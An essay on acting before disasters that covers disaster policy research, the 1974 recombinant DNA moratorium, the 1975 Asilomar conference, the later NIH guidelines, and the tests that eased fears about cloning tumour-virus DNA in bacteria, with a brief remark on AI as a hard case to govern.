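# Acting before the disaster: recombinant DNA, blinding lasers, Y2K and the case of AI

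## Why rules usually follow disasters, and what counts as acting first

In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms in the laboratory), and in 1976 the US government issued safety rules for the work. On 13 October 1995 countries agreed on a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons. In the years before 2000, companies and governments spent billions of dollars fixing the Y2K problem, in which computer programs that stored the year as two digits could mistake 2000 for 1900.

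Preemptive governance means rules, bans or repairs adopted before the harm they address has occurred on any serious scale. In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, the political scientist Rob DeLeo calls the problems it deals with "anticipatory", meaning that they lie in the future and the prospect of a catastrophe causes the concern. Most safety rules also aim to prevent future harm, but they respond to harm that has already occurred. Airport screening after 11 September 2001, for example, aims to prevent another attack.

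"Before" can mean several things, and how much foresight a precaution took depends on which. People can act:

- before the technology exists, on the strength of a prediction alone;
- before anyone uses it, when there are designs or prototypes to examine but little experience;
- before it harms anyone, when the technology is in use and the danger is still an argument;
- before it does harm on a large scale, when small malfunctions or accidents have already shown how a big one would come about.

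The three cases can be placed on that list only provisionally, and none belongs at the top. Blinding lasers come nearest because armies had prototypes by 1995 but had not used them on any scale, so the ban roughly counts as action before use. Recombinant DNA was already a working laboratory technique when the biologists called their halt, but nobody was known to have fallen ill from it, so the halt counts as action before harm. Y2K belongs at the bottom because computers had run on two-digit years for decades, and some had already failed on dates beyond 1999.

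Action that meets the strictest standard for acting first seems to be very rare. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for efforts to address severe, complex problems decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback. Feedback here means information gained while preparing about whether the danger is real and the remedy works. The group checked about 20 leads and found no clear example. It scored cases from 0 to 10, giving the most weight to how many years ahead people acted and how little feedback they had. The physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret scored highest, at 7.24. Y2K scored 5.76 and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA scored 5.70, both close to the average. One researcher spent about half an hour on each case, so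 the decimals mean little. Still, even preparations that at first seemed to have had no feedback turned out to have had some.

### How disasters open the agenda

Rules usually follow disasters. The standard explanation in political science goes back to John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as three streams of activity that run side by side. In the first, problems compete for officials' attention. In the second, specialists put forward policies as solutions. The third, politics, covers who holds office, what interest groups prefer and what officials take the public mood to be. A proposal can get onto the crowded government agenda when the three streams meet, a short period called a policy window. The political shift can be as small as the appointment of a new judge, an example given in Brookings'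 *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most policy windows close unused because attention jumps to another problem before anyone can devise a solution from scratch. Reformers therefore need a solution ready before the window opens.

In Kingdon's account, statistics and evaluations of existing programmes can reveal a problem, but getting anyone to act on it often takes a further push, commonly a focusing event. Thomas Birkland made this loose idea measurable. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms people in a particular area or community, or suggests that such harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at virtually the same time. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill off Alaska in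 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

A disaster does not guarantee reform. DeLeo and colleagues cite evidence that single events tend not to open windows for policy change, and note that school shootings capture attention without often changing policy. A disaster is not strictly necessary for reform, either. Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal the possibility of future harm, so it can cover an early failure, meaning a small but real malfunction or test result that shows how a larger harm would happen. Emerging diseases reach the agenda more gradually, as case counts rise over weeks or months. Anyone who wants to act before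 a disaster has to rely on warnings like these.

### What voters reward

Elections also favour waiting. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward the president's party for spending before natural disasters as they do for spending afterwards. They studied the 3,141 US counties (excluding Alaska's, which do not report election results) across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the incumbent party's vote share in each county with disaster damage, federal relief spending, and federal spending on preparedness, such as flood control, over the three years before the election. They also used county and year fixed effects, which are statistical controls that remove whatever stays constant about a county and whatever moved the whole country in a given election, so in effect the study compares each county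 with itself over time.

Disaster relief won votes for the incumbent party. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party there, or about one extra vote nationally for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal budgets were consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly sixteen to one.

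The study's estimates suggest that preparedness does considerable good, so that ratio does not look sensible. A 1 percent increase in a county's preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was associated with about 0.105 percent less disaster damage in the current one. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so 0.105 percent of it is about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 percent of that is $6.7 million. That works out to $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar spent within a single four-year cycle. Including benefits in later cycles brings the total to about $15, assuming a 4 percent annual interest rate and that preparations lose 6 percent of their value each year.

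The $15 is an average. Healy and Malhotra point out that the government probably does the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would buy less. The government also didn't distribute the money at random. Counties that had supported the president's party got more relief, for example, and although the regressions control for a county's previous vote, they cannot rule out every other difference. But the spending would still be worthwhile even if the true return were much lower than fifteen to one.

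It is less clear why voters behave this way. Short memory does not explain it well, because spending in the final year before an election had much the same effect as spending over all three years. Projects that a president started and finished within one term earned no extra votes. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but showed no response to collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether paying individuals for prevention would win votes.

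A big enough disaster can change this for a while. In January 2005 experts were already calling the flood danger in California's Central Valley a ticking time bomb, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, after a campaign that invoked Katrina, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In New Orleans, concern soon faded. Late in 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

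Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities backed more spending on prevention, even when it meant less relief or higher taxes, and respondents brought up prevention before the interviewers mentioned it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other ballot measures. They suggest that voters do not reward politicians for prevention because few people hear about the prevention their government pays for, whereas relief follows a newsworthy event. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that constituents cared more about relief. Short has since argued, in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on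 prevention.

The two results are compatible. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted for presidents, not what they wanted, and a voter can favour prevention without knowing which party paid for it. Whether voters are uninformed or indifferent makes little difference to a politician drawing up this year's budget, but it matters for the remedy. Publicity should help if voters are uninformed, and would do little if they were indifferent.

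### When nothing happens

Successful prevention is hard to publicize because it leaves no disaster to point to. The danger then looks smaller than it was and the effort looks unnecessary, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. People cannot see what would have happened had nobody acted, so they cannot see what the precaution achieved. The benefit of relief is easier to see, since a farmer who gets a cheque for a ruined crop knows what it is worth.

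Healy and Malhotra give the example of Project Impact, a US Federal Emergency Management Agency programme that chose 57 communities in the late 1990s for grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area of Washington State. Observers credited the programme with helping to limit the damage.

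The paradox is easy to abuse, though. Disaster also fails to arrive when the danger was imaginary, so anyone who wasted a lot of money on prevention can claim that it worked. People still argue about whether the spending on Y2K prevented a disaster or was wasted, although *A Tale of Two Thousands*, in Communications of the ACM, counted the repairs as a success soon after the date had passed.

A fairer way to judge a precaution is by what people could reasonably have known when they chose it. In its simplest form, a precaution pays if

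*C* < *p* × *L* × *r*

where *C* is its cost, *p* the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the loss if the harm comes, and *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The right-hand side is the average loss that the precaution avoids.

Suppose a river town has a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic flood in the next thirty years. The flood would cost $400 million, and a barrier would remove three quarters of the risk. The barrier is therefore worth 0.05 × $400 million × 0.75, or $15 million, so the town should build it if it costs $10 million. There is a 95 percent chance that the flood never comes and the barrier goes unused, but building it would still have been the right decision. If twenty such towns on separate rivers built barriers, they would spend $200 million. On average, one town would flood and its barrier would save $300 million, leaving the towns $100 million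 ahead as a group even though the other nineteen barriers went unused. If each barrier cost $20 million, the towns should not build them, and a flood the following spring would not make that decision a mistake.

The cost in the formula has to include whatever people give up by being careful, such as the discoveries that a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt to an activity) delays. The formula also treats a gamble as equivalent to its average outcome, which is wrong for a town that could not survive the loss. And the answer can depend on small differences in *p*. The $10 million barrier breaks even at a probability of about 3.3 percent, so an engineer who puts the risk at 2 percent will oppose it and one who puts it at 5 percent will support it. A few dry years will not show which of them is right.

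### Acting while little is known

Nobody has a good value of *p* for a new technology, because there is no equivalent of a river's old flood records. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, when people could still steer it, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In the cost test, *C* is small while *p* and *L* are still guesses, and it has grown by the time anyone can measure them. His advice included keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct.

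Preemptive governance has sometimes worked, so the dilemma is not absolute. Edward Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, separates knowledge of a risk from the legal, political and practical capacity to control it, and looks for cases in which strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. A new technology may cause harm in a way regulators already understand. They can understand the pollutants from an unfamiliar engine, for example, without understanding everything about the engine. Blinding lasers and two-digit years seem to fit here too, since people could foresee the harm from either without new science. Civil aviation and nuclear power are too complex to analyse fully, but a limited number of expert organisations run them and can build in layers of protection. Parson thinks the hardest cases include weakly defined technologies such as artificial intelligence.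 The term covers many capabilities, and the harm depends heavily on how people use them, so rules written for artificial intelligence as a whole are likely to miss the harmful uses.

Parson describes recombinant DNA as a case of very poor knowledge but unusually strong control. Experts could not agree whether a catastrophe was possible. But the risk came from scientific research, which depended largely on public money, and the researchers formed a small, close network that could debate it with little inflammatory rhetoric. Parson counts the case as a success, but he adds that when knowledge is that poor, the decision to go ahead may have been a gamble that happened to turn out well.

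## Recombinant DNA, 1971–1975: the moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In 1971, the small network of researchers that Parson describes began to worry about an experiment that a laboratory at Stanford University was planning. The laboratory intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Over the next four years, biologists argued about this experiment and others like it, stopped doing some of them, and then agreed on rules for resuming them.

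### Cutting and joining DNA

Unrelated species do not normally exchange genes. Stanley Cohen, in *The Manipulation of Genes*, put this down to natural barriers that biologists still understood poorly. Cohen, a geneticist at Stanford, was one of the inventors of a way round them. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Cut the DNA. A restriction enzyme is a protein that cuts DNA wherever it meets a particular short sequence. The one that made the work easy, EcoRI, leaves a short single strand hanging from each cut end.
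2. Join two pieces. Any two pieces of DNA that EcoRI has cut have matching ends, whichever organisms they came from, so the ends cling together in a test tube. A second enzyme, ligase, seals the join.
3. Put the result into a bacterium. One of the two pieces is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that sits apart from the bacterium's chromosome and copies itself.
4. Let the bacteria grow. The plasmid copies the foreign gene along with itself. If it also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, the researcher can add that antibiotic and kill every bacterium that failed to take up the plasmid.

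Biologists clone a gene by letting *E. coli* that carry it multiply until there are enough copies to study. A single bacterium can become 100 billion in a day, according to a documentary quoted in the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025).

The Stanford plan was to put genes from SV40, a virus that might cause cancer, into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* swaps DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If bacteria carrying the virus's genes escaped from a laboratory, they might multiply in someone's gut and pass the genes on, so that cancer could spread like an infection.

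Every step in that story was a guess. Nobody knew whether a bacterium could make proteins from an animal virus's genes, or whether the usual laboratory strain, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s, could still thrive in a human being. Some evidence was reassuring. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that SV40 had contaminated some early polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells. Several million people had received the contaminated vaccine, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. But this didn't show what a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes might do.

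### One laboratory stops

The laboratory belonged to Paul Berg, a biochemist who wanted to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined him in December 1970, took on the reverse experiment. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she meant to grow SV40 genes in *E. coli* to find out what each one did. The National Library of Medicine writes in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* that Berg had not planned to put his recombinants into bacteria. That may be true of his own experiment, but Yi's account, which draws on a 1977 interview with Mertz, leaves little doubt that she planned to put hers into bacteria.

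In June 1971 Mertz took a summer course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and described her plan to the class. Her instructor, a 31-year-old microbiologist, Robert Pollack, was appalled. He telephoned Berg on 28 June and told him, among other things, to use a virus that could not grow in a human gut bacterium. The safety rules of 1975 were based on the same idea.

Berg was outraged at first. Then he consulted colleagues and found that he could not convince himself the experiment was free of risk. He later explained that he would have gone ahead if he alone had been exposed, but did not think he could make that choice for the people around him. He dropped the work before the end of the year. By then David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, had joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid, making the first DNA molecule from two unrelated species. Nobody in the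 laboratory put it into a living cell. At a meeting in 1972, someone asked Mertz whether she had tried her own version in *E. coli*, and she answered that she had sterilised it instead.

In January 1973 Berg gathered about 100 scientists, nearly all of them American, at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. They reviewed the evidence and found no case in which a known virus had caused cancer in a human. They also argued about how much caution was justified. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for controlling cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one of the most cautious people in the field, told Fredrickson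 that he left the meeting less worried about laboratory viruses.

Around the same time, Berg began taking blood samples from his staff. All had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure, though Yi reports no illness. Some may have got the antibodies from polio vaccine. But until shortly before then, researchers had routinely sucked virus cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them, so laboratory organisms could plausibly have been getting into people.

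### From one experiment to any DNA

While Berg was holding back, the work became much easier. His laboratory's original method needed six enzymes, and Mertz doubted that anyone outside Stanford had all six. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis, a new member of the Stanford department, discovered that EcoRI leaves matching ends when it cuts DNA, which reduced the number of enzymes needed to two. Mertz has said that a bright high-school student could then have done the work. Berg's restraint had been nearly enough to stop this kind of work everywhere, but now other laboratories could do it without him.

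Others soon moved ahead. At a conference in Honolulu in November 1972, Cohen agreed to collaborate with Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory in San Francisco supplied EcoRI. By March 1973 they had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and grown the combined plasmid in *E. coli*. When Boyer described the experiment that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, someone in the room called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

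Two young researchers from Cambridge, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs set aside half an hour on the last morning. Those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, and by a smaller majority to make the letter public. In an early version of the letter, Singer and Söll (1973) warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem. The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee.

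By October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, working with Cohen and Boyer, had put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. Morrow chose frog DNA partly because he had seen what happened to Mertz's project and thought frog DNA was unlikely to alarm anyone. He had not told Berg, who was upset to find that his group had lost its claim to be first. Berg's caution had put him at a disadvantage in a competitive field.

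The success also brought many requests for Cohen's plasmid, then the only one known to work for these experiments. Berg said that some callers described "some kind of a horror experiment" and, when he questioned them, turned out not to have thought about the danger. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the requests came from scientists planning the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

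### What the moratorium covered

Berg's committee met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. One member, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments, and they did roughly that. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

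- type 1, making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria lacked, as well as plasmids with combinations of antibiotic resistance not found in nature;
- type 2, joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

Mertz's abandoned experiment was type 2, while Morrow's fell outside both types. For work that put animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully, because the DNA of many animal cells contains sequences also found in tumour viruses. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975 to decide what to do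 next.

The committee had no legal power to enforce the moratorium, nobody inspected laboratories, and there was no penalty for carrying on. Any competent molecular biology laboratory with a suitable plasmid could have broken the moratorium.

As far as anyone knows, no scientist broke the moratorium. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, and the National Library of Medicine both describe compliance as universal. Grace relies on Berg, who organised the pause and had reason to think well of it, and there were no inspections to confirm compliance. But an academic had little to gain from breaking the moratorium in secret, since earning credit for a discovery meant publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. A weapons laboratory that never published would have been much harder to catch. There is also some direct evidence of sacrifice in a 16-page memorandum that Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist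 at the University of Alabama, sent to hundreds of colleagues, promising to stop type 1 experiments he had already begun.

Grace attributes compliance mostly to informal pressure. The field was small enough for its leading members to know one another, and the signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from carrying on. The same scientists judged one another's grant applications, so a reputation for recklessness could probably have cost someone funding. The request was also modest. The committee kept its list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, which left plenty of recombinant DNA work open, and the promised meeting meant that the pause would soon be reviewed. Someone who complied lost about seven months on certain experiments and could expect rivals to lose the same. It is hard to tell from this whether the same people would have kept a ten-year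 moratorium.

### Who came to Asilomar, and what they left out

The second Asilomar meeting, the one people now call Asilomar, ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Fredrickson puts the attendance at about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from 12 countries outside the United States. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts 153 participants, 50 of them foreign scientists. Berg had the final say on the invitations. A few lawyers also attended, as did sixteen journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

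Most participants worked on recombinant DNA or in a closely related field. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, regretted that there were no ecologists with a wider view. The technology's strongest critics were also absent. Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard was invited only after Pollack had declined, and he declined too because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop altogether. Science for the People, an activist group that included Beckwith, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this research wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

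David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and the use of the technique in weapons. He thought the values and politics involved would confuse the technical discussion. Berg later added that the participants had no control over germ warfare, that there was too little time, and that medical uses were too speculative to discuss. One working group raised the subject of weapons anyway, in a statement recommending a treaty to ban military applications.

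Berg and Baltimore believe that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticises this narrow focus, because the organisers considered only the experiments that scientists wanted to do and left out commercial uses and misuse. Berg and Baltimore are probably right that a broader meeting could not have agreed on anything in three and a half days. But that is a reason for holding a second meeting on the other questions, which were still important.

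### The argument, the lawyers and the vote

On the second day, a working group on plasmids presented a long, strict set of rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause one. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that the recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Watson, who had signed the letter of July 1974, now wanted the moratorium to end without the restrictions in the report. Singer asked him what had changed. The conference tapes contain no reply, but the journalist Victor McElheny, who was there, summed up Watson's position as a refusal to let rules about unquantifiable risks put him out of business. His complaint about the rules was fair, but a risk that nobody can quantify might still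 be large.

By the third evening there was still no agreement, and most of the talks had been ordinary scientific ones. Singer's husband Daniel, a lawyer, had organised a legal session for that evening. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls that the couple privately asked him to shake things up. He told the scientists that academic freedom did not include freedom to injure other people, and that they were not competent to decide alone how much risk was acceptable, because that was an ethical judgement. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained that an injured person could sue both the scientist and the university for millions of dollars, and that a jury would help decide the case. He also pointed out that federal law required employers to keep workplaces free of hazards, not just "reasonably free" of them.

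By most accounts the session frightened people. It gave them a personal reason to want clear rules, and Fredrickson thinks it also made them determined to show that scientists could finish what they had started. The organising committee stayed up that night writing a statement.

Capron had also warned that any appearance of self-interest would bring disaster on them. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique the previous November, during the moratorium. Berg knew, but most participants did not. Stanford's lawyers said neither inventor would profit personally, but the news could have wrecked the meeting.

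The participants had until noon on Thursday to agree, because their booking was ending. Berg preferred to avoid formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, a British-based molecular biologist on the committee, forced one by proposing that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Nearly everyone agreed. After hours of argument about details, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement as the lunch bell rang. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing the wording. An observer counted about four hands against, including those of Cohen, Watson and Lederberg. Kourilsky and Waclaw Szybalski, an American geneticist, told Fredrickson that they had also voted no, which would make five.

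The lopsided vote probably overstates how much people agreed. Cohen later said it was the first time he had seen scientists afraid to speak their minds about a scientific matter. Grace notes that the organisers kept editing the statement after the vote, which annoyed some who had supported it. Even so, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, until the detailed NIH guidelines replaced it in 1976.

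### Containment to match the risk

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on the rule that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment means keeping laboratory organisms from escaping or from surviving outside. Physical containment uses measures such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Biological containment, which Brenner championed at the conference, uses bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the new gene) that cannot move into other hosts. The statement sets out four levels of containment, each including the precautions of the ones before it.

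| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well-understood hazards, expected to be tiny | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism, with evidence that they are not appreciably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of an organism that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, transfers inside safety cabinets, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria and vectors |
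| High | Possible severe harm to people or the environment | Airlocks, changes of clothing, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria and vectors |

The Asilomar conference also recommended putting off some experiments altogether. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

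The participants put so much hope in weakened bacteria because very few would survive an escape. Suppose a flask holds 100 billion bacteria and an accident releases one in a million, or 100,000. If only one in ten million of the weakened strain can survive outside the lab, the expected number of survivors is 0.01, so about one such accident in a hundred would leave a living bacterium behind. Physical containment alone would have to be ten million times better to do as well. This calculation assumes that the survival rate is right and that the bacteria do not regain their strength, so the statement required researchers to test weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

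Mertz wanted to attach SV40 genes to a plasmid and grow them in *E. coli*, which the moratorium had forbidden as a type 2 experiment. The new rules allowed this in a moderate-risk laboratory, but only with bacteria and a vector shown to have little ability to grow outside the laboratory. Such strains were still being developed in 1975, so she would have had to wait. If she purified a piece of the virus shown not to turn cells cancerous, she could start immediately with ordinary *E. coli* at the moderate level, and move down to the low level once safer strains arrived. Morrow's frog DNA needed only low-risk containment from the start, because the participants thought cold-blooded animals were less likely to harbour viruses dangerous to people.

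Berg and colleagues acknowledged that these assignments were guesses, calling the first estimates of risk "difficult and intuitive". The rules often restricted the experiments that would have shown whether an organism was dangerous. The participants therefore chose to begin strictly and raise or lower the levels as evidence came in. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can later correct, and it partly addressed Lederberg's fear of rules that could not change.

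### How far ahead they were looking

The scientists at Asilomar focused on near-term dangers. The committee wrote in its 1974 letter that several groups "are now planning" to make new recombinants, and the callers asking for Cohen's plasmid wanted to use it at once. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away, because experiments that were already possible gave them enough to do. Grace also found that all four levels of containment, and even the class of deferred experiments, seem to have applied to work that was already feasible.

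People had raised longer-range worries before. In 1969 Beckwith's team isolated a single gene from a bacterium, then called a press conference to warn that governments might misuse such work, for instance for eugenics. Other scientists were hostile, amused or perplexed, and research carried on as before. Less than two years later, Pollack objected to one experiment in one laboratory, naming the virus, the bacterium and the people who might catch it, and Berg stopped within months. Baltimore ruled out the longer-range questions in his opening remarks.

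In one passage, the conference's summary statement warns that future large-scale use of the technique in industry, medicine and agriculture might bring serious problems. Its rules included only one specific limit on scale, which applied to cultures of more than ten litres.

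## Recombinant DNA after 1975: the danger that was not found

The Asilomar statement was provisional, so the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) spent the rest of 1975 turning it into detailed guidelines, and adopted a draft in December. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, put the draft to a meeting of scientists and representatives of the public in February 1976, sent the committee a list of questions, and issued the final guidelines that June, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983).

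The guidelines kept the conference's two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment started at EK1, which meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses. EK2 and EK3 required strains that were much less likely to survive an escape, for example because they needed nutrients scarce in nature or because sunlight and bile killed them. The RAC had to approve the survival data before anyone could use such a strain. The guidelines gave the levels required for each type of experiment and banned some experiments outright, including the deliberate release of any recombinant organism into the environment.

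The guidelines were not law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from an institution that broke them. The other main federal funders, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, adopted them too. Each university had a biosafety committee to check the work, and at first also had to sign an agreement to comply. One such form, UCSF's *Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement*, describes an experiment with tumour-virus DNA in plain language and gives the containment it required.

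### Companies, Congress and Cambridge

The obvious gap in the guidelines was private industry, which did not need NIH money. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to find ways to make all researchers follow the guidelines. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which recommended a national law in 1977. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year and heard more than 100 witnesses, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

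Talbot attributes this to disagreement over what the bills should contain. Scientists also worked against them. Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation" because a law would be inflexible. Berg told Grace that he thinks politicians lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technology might make money.

Without waiting for Congress, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all P3 and P4 recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT in the summer of 1976, at first for three months and then for six, while a review board studied the question. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977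 recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

The board could have recommended a ban, but it ended up close to what the biologists had chosen for themselves. This is some evidence against the view that ordinary people would panic if they had a say. It is only one board, and it had the NIH guidelines as a ready-made compromise. Still, several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, also made the guidelines mandatory instead of prohibiting the work.

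Companies mostly seem to have followed the guidelines anyway. From January 1980 the NIH ran a formal scheme for voluntary compliance, and by 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees. Companies also asked permission to exceed the ten-litre limit on some cultures, and the NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Berg thinks industry complied more carefully than almost any university. Company laboratories stood in the middle of towns, and neighbours would probably have picketed one that ignored the rules, so a secure building was the cheaper choice. That sounds plausible, but 51 is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies did not register.

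### What changed scientists' minds

The first big shift came at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson points out that an Asilomar working group had already considered how unlikely such a change was, but the conference moved too fast for anyone to think it through.

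Research with the new technique was also somewhat reassuring. Biologists used recombinant DNA to discover that non-coding stretches, called introns, interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria cannot cut introns out, so they usually cannot make a working protein from an unmodified animal gene. Nobody at Asilomar knew this, so the participants had to guess whether a bacterium carrying a random piece of animal DNA might start producing something toxic.

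The NIH also paid for direct tests of the danger. The best known used polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents and infects mice so easily that even a weak effect should have shown up. If gut bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA could start an infection, mice given bacteria carrying polyoma DNA ought to catch the virus.

To interpret a test like that, researchers need to know how infectious the viral DNA is by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) measured this in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, although the average infective dose was still only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram amounts, at least about a thousand times that dose, did not become infected, so the gut seems to have been a very effective barrier.

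The same NIH group put polyoma DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The mice did not become infected. Injecting purified bacterial viruses that carried two joined copies of the polyoma DNA did infect some mice, but far less efficiently than injecting polyoma itself. The results were about as reassuring as an animal test could be on the specific fear of 1971, that someone might swallow an escaped bacterium and catch a tumour virus from it.

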